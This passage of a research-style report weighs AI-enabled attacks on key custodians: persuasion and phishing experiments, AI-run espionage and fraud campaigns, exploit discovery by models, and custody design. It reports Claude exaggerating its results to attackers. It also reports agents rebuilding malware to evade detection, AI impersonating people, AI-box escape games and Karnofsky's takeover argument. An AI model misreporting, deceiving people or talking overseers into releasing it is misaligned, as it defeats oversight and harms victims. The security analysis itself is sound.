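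The 2026 experiments tested this explanation by limiting the AI's replies to human length and speed. Normally it answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the coached debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. Participants were poor at noticing which claims were false.

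Personal details mattered much less, adding under one point in the 2025 study whichever method the researchers used. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings, including one experiment in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile did significantly better. The evidence does not support the common fear that an AI with someone's data can find an argument that person can't resist. Personal data could still help an attacker impersonate a colleague.

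Larger models are more persuasive, but the gains come slowly. The 2025 study estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points. Other choices in training can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. An attacker would therefore not need the largest model. The best model in that study shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with the 2026 average of about 13. This comparison is rough because the issues and prompts differed, but it suggests steady improvement, with no sign of a sudden leap.

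### From agreeing to acting

An attacker needs a custodian to act, and an AI that is good at changing opinions is not necessarily good at prompting action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to get people to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and email address on another website, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. A conversation with the AI raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two experiments.

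The models and methods that produced the most signatures were different from those that changed opinions most. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It also increased signatures, but by less than any of the other seven methods tested. The increase in signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This is a concern for help desks, because their agents already want to help the people who contact them.

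In the last of the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human experts, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. Nobody in these studies risked a job, broke a rule or acted against an employer.

### Phishing emails and automated calls

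Phishing experiments measure something closer to what an attacker wants. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about each target, then wrote and sent a personalized email. In an experiment with 101 participants, about 54% of those who received the AI's emails clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing. The groups were small, so the comparison with the experts is imprecise. Today's models are also much stronger than the ones tested.

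In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which details make such an email believable. They showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written using increasing amounts of information about them. The simplest version mentioned only the workplace, and the fullest added the person's name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. With each of the three increases in detail, the odds that someone would say they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the simplest version to the fullest. But details that were wrong, vague or out of place made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were simulated, so the study shows what they found convincing, not how often they would click at work.

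*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes the experiment most like a call to a help desk. "Vishing" is phishing by phone. The researchers asked 240 people to play employees who answered outside calls and had access to both public and sensitive company information. The participants did not know that the callers were AI bots. Many gave away sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls. Real employees would probably be more careful, because the company was invented and mistakes had no consequences for the participants. On the other hand, the bots were early ones, and they called as strangers without imitating anyone's voice.

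### Cloned voices and faces

Barrington, Cooper and Farid reported in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time and correctly identified a voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

The largest well-documented fraud of this kind took place at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, in early 2024. An employee received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction and suspected phishing. A video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues convinced the employee, who made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million. Hong Kong police said that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public videos and that the figures in it hardly interacted with the victim.

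In February 2025, callers imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked some of the country's richest people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later found and froze. That May, the FBI warned that callers were using AI voices to pose as senior US officials.

Simple checks can defeat even a good imitation of someone's voice. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Researchers cannot tell from such cases how often cloned voices succeed, because companies seldom report failed attempts and victims may not know whether a voice was artificial.

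### Keeping up false relationships

The attacker behind XZ Utils needed more than two years to win the trust of one project. Romance scams require similar patience, and criminal groups in Southeast Asia run them on an industrial scale. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of them trafficking victims, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). In one group of about 300, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built their trust over weeks of messages. Managers took over when it was time to get the money. According to the interviews, many groups already use language models, for translation among other things.

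The researchers then tested whether an AI could build trust alone. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent that waited before replying, split up its messages and added typing errors to seem human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants and the human partners 18%. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, they accepted its excuses.

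That is only ten people against four, however, and the human partners were not professional scammers. The participants had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on the conversations, while most strangers ignore a scammer's first message. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can hold someone's trust for a week once the conversation has begun, but weak evidence about how much better it would be than a practised fraudster, or whether it could keep up the deception for years.

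### Campaigns that AI agents ran

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. According to AI CERTs, which sells training courses, Anthropic found that the AI carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps. The human attackers chose the targets and approved a few important decisions, such as whether to use stolen passwords. They deceived Claude by telling it that it was testing defences for a legitimate security company. Claude exaggerated its results at times, so the attackers had to check them. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

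A month earlier OpenAI had said that the attackers it found were mostly using AI to speed up old methods. By September 2026 AI was doing more of the work itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies used AI agents to register web addresses, send phishing emails and watch for victims who fell for them. When security software detected the group's malware, the agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. In another, criminals who had broken into a software supplier collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

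In two other cases, operators used Claude to deceive individuals over a sustained period. An operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 messages by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and hold live conversations with the activist's contacts. It also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. In the other case, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters. Claude wrote in the local dialect, translated the replies and, in the role of an expert, checked the messages for mistakes. The operator offered some of the contacts money, and Anthropic suspects that a human intelligence officer was to take over the promising ones.

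These are the closest known examples of AI-run relationships, and they involved only dozens of people. The much larger networks in the same report mostly broadcast messages, which is far easier than gaining someone's trust. One company ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached genuine communities.

In most of these campaigns, people still chose the victims, set the goals and decided what to do with the results. In an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they coordinated AI agents rather than for their technical skill. The same may become true of deception. In August 2025, the company reported that North Korean remote workers were relying on Claude to do programming jobs they could not have held without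 it. All these reports describe only what one company noticed on its own service, and it selected the most striking cases. They leave out attackers who run freely available models on their own computers.

### The AI-box games

The oldest argument for superhuman persuasion is about a custodian. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was debating whether people could safely keep a superintelligent AI in a sealed computer and communicate with it only by text. He thought the AI would talk its keeper into releasing it. Some people were sure that nothing could persuade them, so he offered to play the AI in a text conversation lasting at least two hours. The keeper could win simply by refusing to let the AI out, but was not allowed to stop reading.

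Yudkowsky won the first two games. He then played three more for larger sums of money, winning one and losing two. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret. Yudkowsky argued that if a human could win even occasionally, a much more intelligent machine should be able to win more reliably. If a keeper cannot imagine a convincing argument, that is little evidence that such a machine couldn't find one.

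The games show that a person can break a simple rule despite having a reason to keep it and full warning. But five games with self-selected volunteers cannot establish how common that is. Nothing terrible would happen if the keeper gave in. Because the conversations are secret, nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. A real custodian can also end the conversation or ask a colleague.

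Later forecasts depend on the pace of AI progress. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"* (Dolan, 2025) reported the debate experiment in which GPT-4 beat ordinary internet users about two times out of three, a result much weaker than the headline. The 2026 experiments justify the headline better, if "superhuman" means better on average than the best people available. They do not support the stronger claim that an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

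### The case for a ceiling

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most people believe. Communication could not have evolved if it routinely harmed listeners, so humans check what they hear against what they already know and consider the speaker's competence and incentives. On this view, people are most careful when a mistake would harm them, and many popular false beliefs survive because they have almost no consequences for those who hold them. Kalla and Broockman's review of 49 field experiments in American politics supports this view. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on people's votes in general elections was zero.

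Hackenburg and colleagues also list obstacles to AI persuasion outside the laboratory. An AI has to reach its target through platforms that increasingly verify their users, and then hold the target's attention, whereas participants in their study were paid to talk for a quarter of an hour. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, though so far labelling messages as AI-written has not made them less persuasive.

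Mercier's argument is strong for mass persuasion but less reassuring for custodians, because an attacker needs to convince only one unusually trusting employee who has enough access. In the quiz experiment, some people followed Claude's advice on one question in ten and others on every question. People also sometimes comply with requests that have serious consequences. For about ten years up to 2004, someone posing as a police officer called American restaurants and told managers to strip-search employees, and many obeyed. Investigators learned of about 70 such calls, but nobody knows how many other managers hung up.

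Vigilance also depends on recognising that a request is unusual. The DigiCert analyst who opened a customer's file was doing an ordinary part of the job. An attacker who can make a harmful action look routine does not have to overcome the resistance that Mercier describes, and language models are good at imitating routine messages.

### A custodian with a checklist

Unlike a trained custodian under attack, participants in the political experiments had no rule to follow, no colleague to consult and no reason to verify who they were talking to. A 13-point shift in their opinions therefore does not predict how many support agents would reset a stranger's account. The quiz is more relevant because it involved false information and a penalty for believing it, and the week-long experiment is more relevant because it ended in a request.

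Suppose, generously to the attacker, that AI improved the odds of success with a custodian by as much as it did in these experiments. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Starting from a 5% chance per holder, and assuming that the holders decide independently, the results would be:

| Experiment | Odds with AI compared with a human persuader | Chance per holder | Chance of getting a 3-of-7 key |
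|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Quiz, arguing for wrong answers | 1.5 times | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| Debates, with personal details | 1.8 times | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Week-long relationship | 3.8 times | 17% | 10% |

None of these reaches 30%, a level at which a 3-of-7 key is easier to get than one held by a single person. Reaching it would take an eightfold increase in the odds. Most of the human persuaders in these experiments were amateurs, so the gain over an experienced fraudster would probably be smaller. Still, an effect as large as the one in the week-long experiment would make an attacker about 25 times as likely to get the key, so that experiment is worth repeating with more people.

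A checklist helps only if the support agent cannot skip it, because an attacker will ask for an exception if the agent can make one. The channel may also matter. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to read aloud, so an AI loses the speed that made it so persuasive in writing when it uses the telephone, but keeps it in a support chat like DigiCert's. Companies could limit the length of incoming messages, but speed explains AI's success at changing opinions better than its success at getting people to act. Barring agents from granting exceptions would protect against both kinds of persuasion.

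## Comparing the cost of attacking people with the cost of other attacks

More persuasive AI makes people cheaper to attack, but attackers will still not target custodians if getting the same key another way costs less. The main alternatives are guessing the key and exploiting flaws in the software that handles it.

### Guessing

A common size for a symmetric key is 128 bits, which allows 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Someone who could test 10¹⁸ of them every second would need

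2¹²⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 10¹³ years

to try them all, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average they would find the key halfway through. A million such machines would still need about ten million years. Intelligence doesn't help, because a properly random key has no pattern to discover.

Attackers have to go through software or people unless a breakthrough lets them break the cryptography itself. A mathematical breakthrough could do this for public-key encryption and signatures, which depend on problems that nobody has proved to be hard, such as computing a private key from an elliptic-curve public key. Someone with a fast solution could compute private keys from public certificates without involving a custodian, as anyone could with eMudhra's weak keys. A large enough quantum computer would make the same attack possible on RSA and elliptic curves, and software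 makers are moving to methods designed to resist one. Symmetric encryption is less exposed. The best known quantum search would need about 2⁶⁴ sequential steps to find a 128-bit key, which would take roughly half a million years at a million steps a second.

### Cheaper software flaws

Finding flaws in software used to require scarce experts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers. The model could find and exploit such flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a way into a system in the evening and had a working attack the next morning.

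The model searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The worst, a 27-year-old mistake, let an outsider crash the machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A crash also doesn't give an attacker a key. To get one, they usually need an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control.

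Exploits are getting cheaper too. In 250 trials with known flaws in the Firefox browser, the new model produced a working exploit 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model produced two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* points out that each trial began with a crash someone had already found, and that the test removed the browser's sandbox, which confines hostile web pages. So the 72% success rate is weak evidence about attacks on an ordinary user's browser. But outside those trials, the model combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandbox, and it turned a known Linux flaw into full control of a machine in less than a day for under $2,000. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability to assemble complete attacks worried them most.

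According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic at first gave the model only to roughly 50 organisations so that they could start fixing their software before attackers had similar tools. But when Carlini and colleagues published their results, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Companies also take time to install fixes once they exist. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that in 2025 companies fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws already being exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to do so was 43 days.

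### How intrusions begin

Verizon, an American telecoms company, combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers. Its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's separate breakdown for attacks on organisations' cloud systems.

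| How the intrusion began | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing messages | 16% | 6% (email only) | 15% (email only) |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% (phone only) | 23% (phone only) |
| Stolen passwords and other credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Insiders | Left out | 6% | 14% |
| Another company's compromised systems | Counted separately | 5% | 17% |

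Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that software flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's report. This is partly because Verizon began to count live deception separately. Without that change, the share for stolen credentials would have been 16%, still well below the previous year's 22%. The table records only the first step of each breach, but attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than for any other method Verizon compared. Verizon also left out breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access, so its ranking does not measure how often bribery works.

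Mandiant counts only cases in which it could identify how the attackers got in. Another 10% of these began with "prior compromise", meaning that a different group had already broken in and passed on its access. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the same findings, that the first group often uses malicious advertisements or tricks people into running harmful commands. Many cases that Mandiant files under prior compromise, stolen credentials or malicious websites may therefore have involved deception. Phishing by email and phone, together with insiders, accounts for 23% of the total, and adding all three ambiguous categories would raise that to 50%. The true share of cases involving deception or insiders is somewhere between those figures, compared with 32% for software flaws.

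Cisco Talos (2026) found a different mix of entry methods. In the first quarter of 2026, phishing was the most common, accounting for over a third of the cases in which Talos could determine how the attackers got in.

These percentages don't measure the cost of an attack, because they count only the attacks that succeeded. A million phishing emails that lead to ten breaches count the same as ten phone calls that all succeed. The figures also depend on who was attacking. Google (2026) classes 41% of the groups it observed in 2025 as financially motivated and 16% as spies. A criminal who wants money can move on to an easier victim, but someone who needs one particular key cannot. Most victims had ordinary business data to steal, and probably few guarded it as carefully as a CA guards its root key.

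A more capable attacker might choose differently. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered its data before Anthropic released Mythos. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in exploited flaws more on slow patching than on AI. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The most skilled attackers are the least likely to appear in such counts. Many national security experts told RAND (2024), an American research institute, that most of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

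### Persuasiveness and detection

Suppose an attacker makes repeated attempts on one organisation. Each attempt succeeds with chance s. With chance d, someone notices and ends the campaign. Otherwise the attacker tries again. If P is the chance of eventual success, then

P = s + (1 − s − d) × P

because an attempt that neither succeeds nor raises the alarm leaves the attacker back at the start. Solving this gives

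P = s / (s + d)

| | s | d | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Attacker becomes twice as persuasive | 4% | 2% | 67% |
| Attacker becomes half as noticeable | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| Both | 4% | 1% | 80% |
| Persuasive attacker, but staff report far more attempts | 4% | 20% | 17% |

Only the ratio of s to d matters, so halving d, the chance of detection, helps the attacker as much as doubling s, the chance of success. An AI that makes each request look routine could therefore be as dangerous as one that argues persuasively. Moving from email to the telephone may both raise s and lower d. In the simulated attacks that Verizon examined, the median success rate was 40% higher for calls and text messages than for email, and Mandiant warns that automated defences are much worse at stopping a live conversation.

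Detection helps only if it comes in time, and an attacker who needs one false certificate or one large payment can finish in minutes. According to Kutscher, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, and for 122 days in cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers.

The same numbers give a price. Let c be the cost of an attempt and L the attacker's loss from a detection, which might include abandoned equipment, exposed false identities or arrest. If the attacker moves on to a similar target after each detection, the average cost of a success is

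(c + d × L) / s

If the chance of success (s) and the chance of detection (d) are both 2%, a phone call costs $50 and each detection costs the attacker $10,000, a success costs $12,500. If AI cuts the cost of a call to $1, a success still costs $10,050, of which $10,000 comes from detections. But if the caller is out of reach and loses nothing when someone reports the call, the same cut lowers the cost of a success from $2,500 to $50. Cheap AI labour therefore helps attackers who have little to fear from detection much more than it helps a robber who has to enter someone's home.

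An attacker who is unlikely to succeed against any one organisation can still be likely to succeed against at least one of many. Suppose s is 0.1% and d is 10%, so the chance of ever succeeding against one organisation is about 1%. Against 100 separate organisations, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the first report warned all 100, an attacker who approached them one at a time would have only about a 1% chance overall. An attacker who tried all 100 at once, before a warning could spread, would have a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Sharing warnings quickly can therefore reduce the risk more than training each organisation's staff to be slightly harder to fool. No such warning spread during the registry hijacks of September 2026.

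### The case that people are cheapest

RAND's study is about securing the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. Weights resemble a key in that anyone who has a copy can use them, in this case to run the model. RAND consulted 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, five of which involve recruiting, planting or pressuring people, or gaining influence over the organisation itself. The experts disagreed widely about how feasible some of these methods were but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

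According to RAND, recruiting insiders is easier and less risky than most people assume, because recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want. A foreign government's recruiter might pose as a campaigner for openness when approaching an employee who thinks the organisation is too secretive. The employee may agree to help the campaigner even if they would never help a foreign government, and if they refuse, they can report only a false identity. Recruiters can also ask for a small favour, then threaten to expose it unless the employee does more. In the formula, a tailored lie raises s and lowers L. AI could write a different lie for each employee, and RAND's advice to assume that attacks become more accessible over time applies to recruitment as much as to software.

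The number of attackers might matter more than their skill. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If those copies worked together against humans, they could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or genuine promises. A workforce that size could run thousands of operations like the one against XZ Utils.

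Karnofsky was writing about AI taking over the world, not about stealing keys. He also thinks AIs would find widespread security holes, so by his argument they would make both software and people cheaper to attack. A larger workforce lowers c but not d. Millions of approaches would produce many reports, and custodians who compared them could notice the campaign.

### The case that software gets cheaper first

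Someone who wants to break into a program can run a copy in private, try thousands of inputs and see at once when one works. Ledger's researchers did this with an HSM they had bought. But each attempt on a custodian might lead to a report. Attackers can rehearse a conversation on volunteers or on another AI, but that tells them less about how a particular employee will react.

An exploit also works on every machine that runs the same software, while each person has to be deceived separately. Let F be the cost of developing the exploit, v the cost of using it on one target, and w the cost of deceiving one person. Software is cheaper when the number of targets is greater than

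F / (w − v)

Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 upfront and $10 per target, while deception costs $500 per target. The exploit becomes cheaper overall after about 200 targets. If AI cuts the upfront cost to $10,000, that number falls to about 20. If AI instead cuts the cost of deception to $50 per target, it rises to 2,500.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the cost of attacking people or the cost of attacking software falls faster, and evidence from 2026 suggests that it is software. Between two generations of Anthropic's models, the number of working Firefox exploits rose from two to 181. The persuasion experiments found steady but much smaller gains from one model to the next, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ.

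However, a software fix can protect everyone who installs it, whereas warning one help-desk agent does nothing for the next. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers can use it to remove flaws before releasing a program, but they expect a difficult period first. If they are right, exploits will become cheap for a while and then expensive again. Attacking people could then become the cheapest option, even if AI gets no better at persuasion.

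### The case for well-designed custody

A good custodian makes sure that an attacker can't use a key just by fooling one person or exploiting one flaw. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of defeating the staff and an independent 5% chance of defeating the software. If either is enough to use the key, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the attacker needs both, it is 0.05², or 0.25%, about 39 times lower.

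RAND recommends several measures of this kind against insiders and well-organised criminals. Organisations should cut the number of people with access to the weights and give the rest only a narrow interface that makes copying difficult. They should also require several people to approve sensitive actions, and have two independent layers of security. These measures suit keys too, since an HSM is already a narrow interface and threshold schemes divide approval among several holders.

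Keys are harder to protect than model weights in one respect, because they are so small. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so hardware that limits how fast data can leave a building can slow a thief down. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and someone could read it out over the telephone in a minute, so custodians have to prevent any copying at all. But people can use a key without knowing it, and an employee cannot reveal a key that has never left an HSM. By contrast, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of an AI company's technical know-how could leak in a brief conversation.

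Such arrangements have a mixed record, as the Ronin, Bybit and Chainflip thefts show. RAND notes that organisations that invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, have still suffered severe breaches. It also says skilled attackers can extract secrets from protected hardware by drilling, freezing or probing it, though they must first get hold of the device. Good design makes an attack more expensive, but an owner who believes two layers are independent may discover only after a theft that they are not.

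### Where the positions part

These arguments overlap more than they conflict, and the main disagreement is over what custodians will do. RAND's study supports two of the arguments, since it both warns about insiders and recommends ways to contain them.

Whether attacking people stays cheap depends largely on whether custodians stop letting support agents make exceptions. Companies are reluctant to stop because some genuine customers would then lose their data or money for good.

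The argument about software depends on how quickly custodians install fixes. Kutscher reports that attackers now exploit flaws an average of seven days before a fix is available, while the companies Verizon studied took a median of 43 days to deal with the flaws on the government's list. If AI cuts those 43 days to a few hours, attackers will have far fewer usable flaws. If AI only speeds up the discovery of flaws, attacking software will remain the better option for anyone with many targets.

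The case for custody depends on how many organisations will pay for it and keep it working. Companies fully fixed just 26% of listed flaws in 2025, which is discouraging, though a typical company has far less reason to be careful than a CA. Good custody will probably protect a few very valuable keys, while the safety of most others will probably depend on either software or people, whichever costs less to attack.

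### Three targets

The cheapest attack also depends on how many certificates, accounts or wallets the attacker wants. In each of the following cases, an attacker who wants only one would use a different method from an attacker who wants many.

| What the attacker wants | Route through software | Route through people | Probably cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A CA's offline root key | Almost none while the HSM is disconnected | Several keyholders, or the CA's owners | People, but at a high price |
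| One false website certificate | Flaws in a CA's connected servers | Anyone who can change the domain's records | People, often outside the CA |
| One customer's cloud recovery key | Malware on the customer's computer | The customer, a support agent or a forged legal request | People |
| All of a cloud provider's recovery keys | Flaws in the systems around the key store | Engineers who can change those systems | Software, if flaws keep getting cheaper |
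| One person's wallet | Flaws in the owner's phone or wallet program | The owner | People |
| Thousands of wallets | One flaw in a program they all use | The program's developers | Software |

**A CA's signing key.** Few attackers need to obtain the root key, because a false certificate serves most of the same purposes. They can get one by gaining control of the domain's records, though public logs then give the owner a chance to notice, which raises d. An attacker who wants to misuse a CA's key directly can choose among dozens of CAs, and the calculation for 100 separate targets shows how much that choice helps. The weakest CA is likely to have both outdated servers and few staff, so attacking either may be inexpensive.

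**A cloud provider's recovery keys.** In Mandiant's figures for break-ins to systems that customers run in the cloud, phone calls account for 23% and software flaws for only 6%. This suggests that people are the cheapest way into one organisation's account, but it is not direct evidence about attacks on the provider's own key store. Someone who wants a single recovery key can also impersonate the police. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who sent forged emergency requests.

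An attacker who wants every customer's key needs a method that works at scale. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the kind of program that separates cloud customers who share a computer. The flaw let one customer's virtual machine write into the host computer's memory, although the model could not turn this into a working exploit. A working exploit of such a flaw could repay a large investment, because a provider runs the same program on huge numbers of machines.

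Apple's system for recovering customers' saved passwords shows that good custody is possible. Apple keeps the means of recovery in HSMs that destroy the record after ten wrong guesses at the customer's passcode. The company says it has also destroyed the cards that would let anyone change the devices' software. A caller therefore can't persuade an employee to allow an eleventh guess, though the customer can still give away the passcode.

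**One person's wallet.** A wallet's owner usually has no colleague to consult, no second approver and no security team watching for suspicious requests. Victims often realise what has happened only after the money has gone, so d is close to zero until then. An attacker abroad also risks little if an attempt fails. At $1 per AI call and a 2% success rate, the average theft would cost $50, which makes even small wallets worth attacking. Violence is still too expensive to use against most small wallets, and an exploit for a modern phone is worthwhile only against a very rich owner or thousands of owners at once.

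A second key held elsewhere and a delay on large payments would change those odds by raising d before the money moves.
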